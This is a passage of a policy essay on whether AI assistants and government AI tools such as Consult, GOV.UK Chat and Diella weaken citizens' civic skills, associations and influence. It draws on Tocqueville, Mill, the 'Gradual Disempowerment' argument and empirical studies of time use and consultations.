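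Television probably did this by filling people's evenings. Broadband fills evenings too, but it also lets people look up their rights, compare prices and pay the council without speaking to anybody. It is hard to know how much of the British decline came from entertainment and how much from needing other people less. If it was mostly entertainment, the decline is better evidence about the effects of video than about those of AI assistants.

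### Chatbots as company

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to for friendship or romance. Like watching television, talking to them is something people do for its own sake. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) tested how this affects human relationships by randomly assigning 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Compared with the games, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. However, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends.

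Ten minutes a day is very little, and some people talk to companions for hours. In a larger trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people spoke or typed, and whether they talked about personal matters. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. And since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it can't show how they would have fared without one.

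The trial with word games doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that people became less lonely after giving up their AI assistants, because adding a few minutes of chatbot use to someone's day is different from taking away an assistant they have come to rely on. Those assistants also gave practical help, and answering small questions may have displaced more contact with other people than a companion's long conversations do.

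Still, loneliness is the wrong measure for Tocqueville's purposes, because people absorbed in family and friends may not be lonely. If AI assistants left friendships intact but kept people away from the tenants' association, a trial that measured only loneliness and time with friends would show no effect. A better trial would count how many people came to the association's next meeting and how many of them agreed to do something before the following one.

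### The closest precedent

Of these cases, broadband is the most like AI assistance. Households buy it privately, can use it at any hour for many purposes, and don't have to join a group or win an election to get it. Television offers little practical help, while a welfare state needs citizens to vote for it and often works through their associations. The discouraging British results on broadband are therefore stronger evidence about AI's likely effect on associations than the encouraging Nordic results on welfare states.

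The New Deal is a better guide to which associations would suffer. Government relief took over work that churches had been doing, as an assistant might take over a tenants' association's letters and forms. The churches kept their congregations because people also came to worship. A tenants' association that also holds a summer party and runs the community garden might survive in the same way, but one that only does casework would give its members no other reason to come.

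The British broadband results could overstate the harm an AI assistant would do to civic associations. Much of what broadband brought into the home competed with meetings for people's time, whereas an assistant that finishes a tax return in ten minutes frees the rest of the evening, and some people would spend it at a meeting. But many people first go to a meeting because they have a problem they can't solve alone, and the assistant may remove that reason by solving the problem for them.

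## What changes when public institutions rely on AI?

People could keep their skills and associations and still lose influence if public bodies no longer needed them for anything. Tocqueville had little reason to consider this, because no state of his day could run without clerks, soldiers and taxpayers.

### A state that needs its citizens less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their people partly because they had to. A state needs people to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which gives them bargaining power. Governments paid for schools because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights because they wanted willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. People visibly influence a state through elections and consultations, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the state's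 everyday need for cooperation may matter more.

They expect AI to weaken a government's need for its people in three ways. If AI did most of the work in the economy, a government could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to educate its people. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer police and soldiers who could refuse orders, and would make protest easier to prevent. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for people to use without AI.

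The closest precedent is what political scientists call a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil. Its people pay little tax and take less part in politics, and its rulers can afford to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

Governments could come to rely on AI without anyone planning it. They would adopt it because it is cheaper than officials, because rival states have it, and because it doesn't take bribes or build a following. Services might well improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what existing ones mean.

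The result might look a lot like the mild, providing power Tocqueville described. In his account, citizens withdraw first and the state takes over what they have stopped doing, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account the state can change first, while its citizens are as capable and public-spirited as ever. Practice at running meetings, which is most of Tocqueville's remedy, would then do little good by itself. The two processes could also reinforce each other, since people who find that meetings change nothing will probably stop going.

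Voting may protect citizens better than this argument implies. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state with working elections and courts might not start to behave like an oil monarchy just because its revenue came from machines. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children who work, and that no democracy has yet had to survive without needing most people's work. Both points are true, so history can't settle the question either way.

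Most governments still depend heavily on taxing their people. So far, AI has mainly begun to replace some of the work of officials.

### Three systems in late 2026

| | Consult (Britain) | GOV.UK Chat (Britain) | Diella (Albania) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI does** | Sorts responses to public consultations by theme | Answers questions using official guidance | Began as a chatbot; its work on government tenders has yet to start |
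| **Who checks it** | Officials approve the themes and can correct the sorting | Government staff monitor it, and users can follow links to the guidance | Officials are supposed to keep the final decision |
| **Measured accuracy** | 0.816 out of 1, against officials who had seen its answers | 90%, by the government's own assessment | Nothing to measure yet on tenders |
| **What people can contest** | The tool has no appeals process | The taxpayer is responsible for acting on a wrong answer | Too early to tell |

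**Consult.** The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult, an AI tool, suggests themes for each question, which the policy team edits and approves. Consult then assigns these themes to each response and shows officials how often each one comes up. The team that built it describes its progress in the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. In September 2026 the team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. *Consult* (2026), a government notice for officials who want to use the tool, gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout.

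For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult, an AI tool, found in 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. The evaluation mainly used the F1 score, which measures how much two sets of themes overlap. If Consult finds themes A and B in a response and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

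This comparison favors the tool, because the reviewers saw its answers first and only corrected them. Suppose two people proofread the same letter and each changes a different word. Each version differs from the original by one word, but the two differ from each other by two. In the same way, two reviewers who separately edit the same list of themes will tend to stay closer to the list than to each other, even if the list isn't very good. The reviewers in this comparison also worked fast, with a median of 19 seconds per response.

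In an earlier and much smaller test, a senior adviser supplied the correct themes. Consult matched them 62% of the time, and two human labellers did so 70–73% of the time, according to a record that Britain's science department, DSIT, published in May 2025. Consult was then using GPT-4o, now an old model, so it may do better today. In a fair test, some reviewers would label responses without seeing the tool's answers.

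The results are harder to interpret for an organised campaign whose supporters responded through a separate website. Consult first scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, its score rose to about 0.86. Better themes may explain some of the rise, but reviewers may also have been more willing to accept what they saw.

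Correcting the mistakes in the main evaluation moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking, and Consult did about equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people. But the Incubator ranked only themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses. That cutoff would be sensible for an opinion poll, but a consultation also lets one person point out a problem that officials have missed.

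DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Ministers decide the policy, but the sorting affects which arguments they hear, and someone whose point ended up under the wrong theme would probably never find out. The department acknowledged legal concerns about ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response, but it later announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response. They would still review the themes and be able to search the responses.

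The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant, in its phone app in May 2026. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the assistant draws on 80,000 pages of official guidance and does not try to give advice. About 7,800 people used it in the first few weeks, before the government had publicised it. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by the launch.

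GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the share of accurate answers rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors applied a strict standard, and many of the answers they marked as inaccurate were only incomplete. But the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, got some answers that were wrong when it tried the assistant for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when the giver may owe tax as if they had sold the house at its market value. LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it asked far fewer questions than GDS had.

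LITRG advises people to keep screenshots of the assistant's answers, but warns that taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right. Tocqueville's tutelary power managed people's business for them, whereas the assistant only gives them answers and leaves them responsible for any mistakes in them. Users therefore still have a reason to read the guidance themselves.

Albanian prime minister Edi Rama promoted the government chatbot Diella to minister in September 2025 and promised that it would help clean up public procurement. Its speech to parliament, reported by DW, included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." As the Tirana Times notes, a presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so a human politician still answers for what it does.

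Diella still has no working role in tenders. In a 2026 speech, published by the Albanian Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella is to oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, while people continue to make the decisions. Rama also said that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If so, most of that drop came before Diella existed.

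Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations are unproven, but they show why an incorruptible machine isn't enough to prevent corruption. A bidder who lost a contract would need to know who had written the specifications and who could change how the system scored bids.

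### Do better services make better citizens?

The published results for GOV.UK Chat don't show that prompt answers make people trust government more, or that greater trust leads them to take more part in public life, though both are possible. In a survey of people who had tried it in the app, GDS found that 73% thought it useful and 64% were satisfied, apparently based on only 45 replies. Someone can be pleased with a quick answer about childcare without trusting ministers more or attending a public meeting.

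The earlier evidence on welfare states is more encouraging. Van Oorschot and Arts found more trust and more active associations in countries that spent more on welfare, although they couldn't show that the spending was the cause. GDS could directly test the effect of AI assistance on civic participation by offering its assistant to a random half of the people who ring a government helpline. If those people were later more likely than the other half to vote or respond to a consultation, the assistant would be encouraging participation as well as saving time.

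### AI on both sides of a consultation

Residents can use an AI assistant to write to the council, and officials can use a tool like Consult to sort the responses. Nobody knows what share of responses AI now writes. Suppose a council plans to cut a bus route. Without AI, 100 people would have written in, and 30 of them would have explained that they take the bus to dialysis.

With AI, a letter takes a minute to write, so another 900 people object. They give their assistants no reasons, so the assistants supply the usual ones: elderly passengers, air quality and trade on the high street. The council's tool counts each of these themes in at least 90% of the letters, and dialysis in 3%.

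The same 30 people have made the same point, but its share of the letters has fallen from 30% to 3%. This would put it below the cut-off the Incubator used for its rankings. The three leading themes mostly reflect what assistants tend to write. Even if the tool sorted every letter perfectly, the council would still get a misleading account of why people want the bus.

The council learns that 900 more people object, but it learns less about how much they care, because writing a letter now takes a minute instead of an evening and so shows very little commitment. If the council only wants to know how many residents oppose the cut, it would do better to survey a random sample of them.

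A consultation can still do some things that a survey can't. Officials can learn about the dialysis patients from it, if assistants ask people for their own reasons and officials look for rare points as well as common ones. The council also has to publish its plans, and residents have grounds for complaint if it ignores what they send. A resident's AI assistant could also check whether the council's summary mentioned dialysis and draft an objection if it didn't.

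The main loss is the chance to develop judgment. The 900 residents haven't had to weigh anything or talk to anyone, and neither have the officials. An official who has read 500 letters about a bus route will probably remember a few of them when the route next comes up for review, while one who has looked at a chart will remember that elderly passengers came first.

But officials didn't always read the letters before AI either. Departments often pay outside contractors up to £100,000 per consultation to do it, according to the Incubator for AI. A tool that lets officials search and open the original responses could bring some of them closer to the public than they were. DSIT also hopes that cheaper analysis will allow departments to hold more consultations. An F1 score doesn't measure whether the extra consultations would change any decisions. Departments would need to compare how often they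 amended their proposals before and after adopting the tool, and how often an unusual response was the reason.

### Why it may be hard to go back

An office that has used AI for a few months can usually return to its old methods, but after ten years it may not be able to, though nobody decided to give them up.

Problems start when officials stop doing the work themselves and only check what AI produces. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, an essay on courts, universities, the press and democracy, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that handing skilled tasks to AI erodes an institution's expertise and leaves its staff to repair the machine's mistakes. People mostly learn what a good analysis looks like by doing analyses. The first officials to check Consult's work learned this way, but their successors may only ever have seen its answers.

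An office may also stop training people before AI is ready to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this "anticipatory disinvestment" among firms and workers, who have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A department that expects to get Consult in 2027 also has less reason to train analysts now.

The workload then grows to match what the tool can handle. In the small early test, Consult was more than 120 times as fast as people. Suppose a department uses that speed to hold three times as many consultations, and residents' AI assistants triple the number of responses to each. The department now has nine times as many responses, too many to read by hand even if it rehired all its former analysts. The larger workload may be harder to reverse than the loss of skill, because a department can train new analysts in a year or two but can't make people send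 fewer responses.

Britain has taken some precautions against depending on a single supplier. The Incubator has published Consult's code, and GDS built its assistant, which currently runs on Anthropic's Claude models, to switch to new models as they appear. The government has also chosen Anthropic to develop a more active assistant, initially for jobseekers. According to The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*, the company's engineers are working with officials so that the government can eventually run it alone. The official notice for what appears to be the same pilot, from GDS (2025), lists the contract's estimated value as £0.

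These precautions help a government change its AI, but not manage without it. That would require some officials to keep doing the work themselves. A department could have them analyse a sample of every consultation without seeing the tool's answers, which would maintain their skills and measure the tool's accuracy more fairly.

### Can a bureaucracy do without people?

Hartzog and Silbey think AI will do much more damage than this. They call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions, by which they mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital. These norms survive because people keep applying, debating and adjusting them. Organisations have to adapt as well. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began by fighting polio. After the polio vaccine succeeded, somebody had to see that this job was nearly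 done and persuade the others to turn to birth defects and premature births.

Hartzog and Silbey think AI removes the occasions for this. It automates choices that people used to stop and argue about, and gives colleagues fewer reasons to talk to one another. They think the harm comes from using AI as its makers designed it to work, and doesn't require any misuse.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi distrust sweeping predictions of this kind. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person, would not necessarily produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They see AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, systematically reorganises relations between people. Someone who uses a language model is dealing indirectly with the many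 people who wrote the text it was trained on. Farrell and Shalizi expect the effects on society to be messy and impossible to predict, though researchers can study them as they happen.

Diella fits their view well. Rama presented it as a minister free of human weaknesses, but he answers for it, officials built it, and some of them are now under investigation. If it ever evaluates bids, it will change which people influence contracts without removing human influence.

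Farrell and Shalizi seem to underrate the technology. They describe language models as systems that people can rig up to produce a loose approximation of human reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with agents that can work for hours on a single instruction. But their main point doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Somebody has to decide what an office is for and take the blame when it fails, at least as long as people can still correct the AI or switch it off.

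Consult also suggests that Hartzog and Silbey overstate the importance of design. Officials can use the same tool to avoid reading responses or to find the ones most worth reading, and the government chooses which use to encourage. But Hartzog and Silbey are probably right that officials will be under pressure to read less, because much of the saving comes from cutting the hours people spend reading and discussing responses. Comparing departments that use the same tool under different rules would help. If the departments that require officials to read responses still change their plans because of them, the rules matter more than the design. If consultations lose their effect in every department, Hartzog and Silbey's pessimism will look much more reasonable.

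Kulveit and colleagues' worry applies even if AI replaces most officials rather than all of them. If 40 officials with AI could do the work of 4,000, those 40 would still quarrel, make mistakes and occasionally take bribes, much as Farrell and Shalizi would expect. But the other 3,960 would no longer be there to object to a bad order, or to carry it out so slowly that someone has time to challenge it.

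## If people choose the help freely, what is wrong with it?

Nobody has to ask an AI assistant what the council is doing. People who ask could read the papers themselves, and may know that they are getting out of practice. If the help is accurate and they would rather spend the evening with their children, it is hard to see who has wronged them or why anyone else should object.

### The right to stay at home

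The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant gave the classic defence of leaving politics to others in an 1819 lecture on ancient and modern liberty. He argued that each citizen of a small ancient republic had a real share of power, which made it worth giving up much of private life. A citizen of a large modern state has almost no individual influence and far more to enjoy in private, so it is sensible to let representatives govern, as a rich man lets a steward run his estate. On this view, using an AI assistant is like employing a steward, except that everyone can afford one.

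A recent American trial offers an example of such a choice. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examined how the money affected their work. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, people who got the larger sum worked 1.3 hours a week less on average and used the time mainly for leisure. One of them, Maggie, a single mother of eight who had been working two jobs, could now watch almost a whole film every week. Vivalt said there was "no judgment" of this, since it showed what people actually preferred. Few people would want to tell Maggie that she should have spent the time on civic activities, such as school board meetings.

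Liberals add that the state shouldn't tell her so either. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls rejected civic humanism, the view that taking part in politics is central to a good life. A law based on that view would favour the committee member over the nun and the violinist, who have their own reasonable ideas of how to live. But Rawls accepted a more modest view, classical republicanism, which holds that citizens must take some part in politics because their institutions won't stay free otherwise. So a liberal government can encourage people to attend meetings in order to protect everybody's rights, but not on the grounds that attending makes their lives better. Much of Tocqueville's argument is compatible with this restriction, since he thought that citizens without practice in politics would choose bad rulers.

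Constant ended his lecture with a similar warning that people absorbed in private pleasures would give up their share of power too easily, and that their rulers would gladly spare them every trouble "except those of obeying and paying". He pointed out that a prudent rich man still checks whether his steward is honest and competent. This seems a fair limit on the argument from free choice. People may hand over as much of politics as they like, provided that enough of them can still tell when the steward is cheating and can get together to dismiss him, a much lower requirement than Tocqueville's.

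### Sour grapes

Some people may prefer to stay out of politics only because they have so little chance to get in. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people in the country.

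John Stuart Mill wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that under a good despot, people's minds are "formed by, and consenting to" the surrender of their own energies. If an arrangement produces the consent of the people who live under it, that consent does little to justify the arrangement.

Interviews from the cash trial show how hard it can be to tell whether people have chosen to avoid politics or have adapted to their circumstances. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that some avoided it because they found it frighteningly divisive or had lost faith in it. Others had no mental energy left for it, or knew little about it and lacked the time or contacts to learn more. One recipient had decided that "my personal peace is more important" than anything going on outside. That may be a considered choice, but someone who had given up hope of being heard might say the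 same.

The philosopher Serene Khader gives a stricter definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). It covers preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions also bad for it, and that would probably change in better ones. Most people who turn to an AI assistant don't fit this definition, because they are not especially deprived and at first can still go to the residents' association instead. Their children might fit it better if the association closes before they grow up, since they would have no experience of what they say they don't want.

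Researchers could test whether people who say politics doesn't interest them mean it by inviting a random half of them to help decide something real, such as how to spend a neighbourhood fund, with pay and childcare. Their lack of interest was probably genuine if most took part once and never came back, but probably not if many stayed. Nearly everyone's wants adapt to their circumstances, though, and nobody needs to intervene when a retired footballer takes up bowls. If people's preferences have adapted, that is a reason to make sure they can take part, but not a good reason to overrule them.

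### Is there much to lose?

Most people do so little in public life that AI could hardly reduce it much. In *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis calculated that between 2003 and 2010 Americans aged 18 to 65 spent about two hours a week on civic and religious activities combined, and 17 to 19 hours watching television. The two hours include going to church, so politics must have taken less.

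But people can influence politics without doing much. In *The Civic Culture* (1963), a study of five countries, the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba found that many more people thought they could influence the government than had ever tried to. They argued that officials are careful because these people might act. A council may hear from nobody for five years and still keep the swimming pool open, because it knows residents would object if it closed. If residents forgot how to object, attendance at meetings would be no lower than before, but the council would have less reason to keep the pool open.

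A small drop in each person's readiness to act can also greatly reduce what people can do together. In an invented estate of 200 adults, a campaign against the landlord needs at least 12 people. If each adult independently has a 10% chance of turning out, 20 will come on average, and the chance of getting at least 12 is 98%. If AI assistants halve each person's chance to 5%, the average falls to 10 and the chance of getting at least 12 falls to 30%. Most residents would have stayed at home anyway, but together they have lost much of their ability to defend themselves. The size of the loss depends on how many more volunteers they had than they needed. If five were enough, the chance of a campaign would still be 97%.

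Real people don't decide independently, which probably makes the problem worse. One recipient in the cash trial told OpenResearch that she had started going to political events, which she had never expected to do, through a friend she met while volunteering at a health clinic. If that friend had stayed at home, she might well have stayed at home too. Like the hundred households who each had a good reason to leave their tenants' association, people who withdraw from politics take away something that others were relying on. The others may have no right to demand that they stay, but the decision to withdraw still affects them.

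### Better decisions, whoever makes them

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks we should care less about who takes part in politics and more about its results. According to Georgetown's summary of his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, he argues that citizens have a right to competent government, similar to a defendant's right to a fair trial. He thinks most voters are too ignorant and irrational to provide it, and that research shows taking part in politics tends to make people "more irrational, biased, and mean". He favours epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. According to a Cato Institute review, this could mean that people need a licence to vote, just as physicians must prove their competence before they practise.

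Brennan's argument can support AI assistance, although it isn't about AI. If an assistant gives voters a more accurate understanding than they would have reached by themselves, everyone benefits, because everyone lives under the government those voters choose. Someone who cares most about good hospitals might accept a loss of civic skill to get them, as Luck accepts some loss of freedom.

But government won't necessarily be competent if people choose to withdraw from politics. Brennan divides citizens into "hobbits", who hardly think about politics, "hooligans", who support their side as others support a football team, and "vulcans", who weigh the evidence calmly and are rare. If assistants allowed the hobbits to forget about politics, the hooligans would have more influence. If the hobbits instead kept voting as their assistants advised, someone competent would have to check the assistants.

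Mill partly agreed with Brennan, since he wanted educated people to have extra votes. But he thought every adult should be able to qualify for at least one vote, because even well-meaning rulers overlook people who can't speak up for themselves. He doubted that any leading member of Parliament saw strikes from any side but the employers'. Though these members were educated, on Mill's account they lacked knowledge that any striker could have given them.

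Mill answered the argument from results most directly in his third chapter, which attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. He first grants the despot good laws, light taxes, fair courts and the best people in every important post. He points out that this is a huge concession, because the despot would have to see everything and supervise every office in every district within a 24-hour day. AI would have less trouble doing this than any king. Mill then asks what sort of people would develop under such a government, with "all the thinking that has relation to collective interests done for them".

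Mill thought people under a good despot would become passive, because hardly anyone bothers to think about a subject if their thoughts can't have any effect. They would still run their own households, and a few would study science or train for the bureaucracy. But most would know public affairs only the way people who have never handled a tool know a craft. They would also stop caring about their country, since they had nothing to do for it. Mill concluded that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism is more harmful than a bad one, because it saps people's energies more. He also expected good government that a people had no part in making to last no longer than freedom usually does when a foreign army delivers it.

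Mill's explanation fits freely chosen help less well. The despot's subjects have no reason to think about politics because they have no say in it. A voter with an assistant still has a vote, and a good argument at a public meeting may still win. The assistant only makes it less necessary for the voter to work out that argument. Mill's explanation would fully apply if public bodies also stopped listening to citizens.

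Mill's evidence is thin too. He appeals to "the whole testimony of history", but relies mostly on Greece, Rome and a contemptuous stereotype of "Oriental" peoples. He had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed millions of Indians without their consent. Modern research gives only mild support to the idea that participation benefits people. Jury service raises some people's turnout a little, and associations seem to attract active citizens more than they train them. Brennan can fairly say that most people gain little from the small amount of politics they do. But Mill needs only the weaker claim that people with no practice would be worse off than people with a little, and studies of people who have a little can't test that.

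Mill also thought that a good despot could not educate the people and keep them content. He argued that any education that makes people more than machines eventually makes them want to control their own affairs. Even Jesuit schooling had this effect, in his view, since the philosophers of the French Enlightenment had been taught by Jesuits. If he was right, an assistant that really taught people about public questions would eventually make them less willing to be looked after.

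### Where the spare hours go

Aristotle thought citizens needed leisure to become good and to take part in politics, so he would have excluded artisans and traders from citizenship in his ideal city. Slaves would do much of the work that made this leisure possible. He remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. AI is rather like such a shuttle, and could give everyone the free time for public life that Aristotle thought only a few could have.

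The Great Recession is one way to test whether people use extra time like this. Aguiar and colleagues used a survey in which 76,203 Americans aged 18 to 65 each reported how they had spent the previous day. They compared states where working hours fell a lot with states where they fell less, and estimated how people spent each lost hour of work. Comparing only the years before and after the crash could have misled them, because leisure had already been growing for decades.

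| Where lost working hours went | Whole period, 2003–2010 | Recession, 2007–08 to 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, including sleep | 52% | 44% |
| Housework, shopping, repairs and care of other adults | 29% | 36% |
| Child care | 4% | 8% |
| Education | 8% | 2% |
| Own medical care | 4% | 7% |
| Job search and informal paid work | 2% | 3% |
| Civic and religious activities | 2% | −2% |

For every ten hours of work they lost over the whole period, people spent about ten extra minutes on civic and religious activities and more than three extra hours on sleep and television. In the recession itself, civic and religious time seems to have fallen slightly, though the difference from earlier years was not statistically significant. A rougher method, which extends the earlier national trend into 2009 and 2010, gives civic and religious activities about 9% of the lost time. The published version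 of the study, *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), lists significant increases in shopping, child care, education and health, but none in civic activity.

Civic and religious activities already took up about 1.5% of people's time outside work, so people apparently spent the extra hours much as they spent the rest. Losing work is a bad model for getting help from AI, because people who have lost their jobs have less money and more worries, and no longer see the colleagues who might have drawn them into a union. But the figure was still only 2.4% when Aguiar and colleagues looked just at employed people.

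The cash trial avoids this problem, because the recipients worked less and had more money. Even so, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation or engagement. Its estimates rule out an effect as large as the usual link between income and turnout would suggest. But recipients gained only 1.3 hours a week, and someone who gained a whole free day might use it differently.

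Extra money may do more for children. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that when poorer families received cash transfers, their children became more likely to vote as adults. That may be because the children were still forming habits that their parents were too old to change, or because the money helped them in other ways, such as at school.

Lack of time does keep some people out of public life, as several of OpenResearch's interviewees said, but giving people more time doesn't seem to bring many of them in. Aristotle would probably have expected this. He blamed the Spartans' lawgiver for training them for war without teaching them how to live at leisure, and thought this was why they declined after they won their empire.

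### Choosing again

People who give up politics for ten years lose little of their freedom as long as they can still return. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end it.

Using an AI assistant resembles selling oneself only in the possible result of many thousands of requests. No single request does much harm, and no owner can force the user to come back. But users who choose to make each request haven't thereby chosen the combined result, especially if the loss is hard to notice along the way.

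Mill treats political power similarly. He accepts a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency if the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever prevents the people from being free, as Solon did in Athens. He cites the emperor Augustus as a warning, saying that his mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against the much worse Tiberius. But decades of civil war had destroyed the Roman republic before Augustus took over, so he may not have caused this loss of spirit.

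The argument from reversibility works like an argument for insurance. Keeping enough people in practice is worth the trouble if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that people will one day need to govern themselves without the help, *q* is the chance that they couldn't recover the ability in time, *L* is the harm if they couldn't, and *c* is the cost of staying in practice. Suppose *p* is 10% over a generation and *q* is 50%. Then the harm only has to be more than 20 times the cost. Since a bad government can do enormous harm and the cost might be a few evenings a year for some of the population, the argument looks strong on these numbers. But if people could easily relearn what they had lost, *q* would be close to zero and the argument would fail.

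Hardly anyone has measured *q*, and it probably varies a good deal with the kind of loss. An adult who once wrote good letters to the council can probably do so again after a few poor attempts. Groups that still exist can also take work back, as American churches did after the welfare cuts of the 1990s. But a town where the last association closed twenty years ago has nobody to show newcomers how to run one, and in a crisis they may not have years to learn. So the difficulty of reversing a loss is a weak reason to worry about rusty skills, but a much stronger reason to worry about losing associations and the people who know how to run them.

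It is also stronger when the people who lose the option are not the ones who gave it up. Adults can decide to do without meetings, but they are partly deciding for their children too. Every generation does this to some extent. Hardly anyone can shoe a horse now, and nobody thinks our great-grandparents wronged us by buying cars. But if we wanted horses back, we could discuss it, vote on it and pay people to learn. A people that had lost the ability to govern itself would have trouble doing any of this, so it would also find its other mistakes harder to reverse.

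## Can AI tools be built to strengthen citizens?

People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can usually still do it without one. The complexity scientist David Krakauer calls such a tool complementary, and calls a tool competitive if people get worse at the task once they lose it. In DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026), Claudia Chwalisz, Sammy McKinney and colleagues apply this distinction to AI in citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people study a public question and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, thinks AI can be either kind, depending on its design.

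If that is right, people could use AI heavily in public life and still be able to govern themselves without it. Developers are trying to achieve this by leaving part of the work to the user, helping people deliberate with one another, or giving each person an agent that deliberates for them.

### Leaving some of the work to the user

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each added a learning mode to their assistants. In this mode the assistant asks what the student already knows, gives hints and checks their understanding instead of answering at once. Students learn partly by trying an answer and finding out what is wrong with it, and they miss this if the assistant solves the problem for them.

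A civic version would work on opinions instead of sums. DemocracyNext describes a proposal by Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud for an "AI Reflector", which would ask people to put their values into words and point out tensions in their reasoning, without suggesting what they think. Assemblies in Japan already use a similar tool, Cartographer. After an expert speaks and takes questions, each member uses it alone to work out what they think and what they still don't understand. Each table then looks at everybody's results on a big screen before the conversation starts, which makes it harder for the most confident person to dominate.

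The resident who wanted to save her bus route could use such a tool too. Before drafting anything, it would ask which journeys she makes and what she would accept instead. She would then go to the public meeting knowing that she needs the bus for hospital appointments, and could answer the councillor who offered a bus every two hours.

The evidence for this approach comes mainly from schools, and it is stronger for the claim that hints avoid harm than for the claim that they help. The Turkish students who practised with a hint-giving tutor did about as well in their exam as those who had practised without AI. Chwalisz and colleagues admit that many civic tools have not yet been tested by taking them away and seeing how people manage, so they have to reason about whether each tool is likely to strengthen or weaken its users.

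Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, warns that the order of the tool's questions and the wording of its summaries influence what users end up thinking. Aoyama calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which the tool assembles a coherent view and the user mistakes it for their own.

Offering several drafts instead of one is a weaker remedy, because choosing a draft takes much less thought than writing one. If an assistant gave the resident three letters, one each about elderly passengers, air quality and the high street, she might pick the best one and never think of the hospital.

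People also have to want the extra work. Anyone can leave a learning mode with a click, and there is little public evidence on how many stay. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with fractions, most participants used the assistant for answers rather than hints. They had little reason to care about fractions, so students with an exam ahead might choose differently. Citizens are probably more like the participants, since they face no exam on public matters such as the council's budget.

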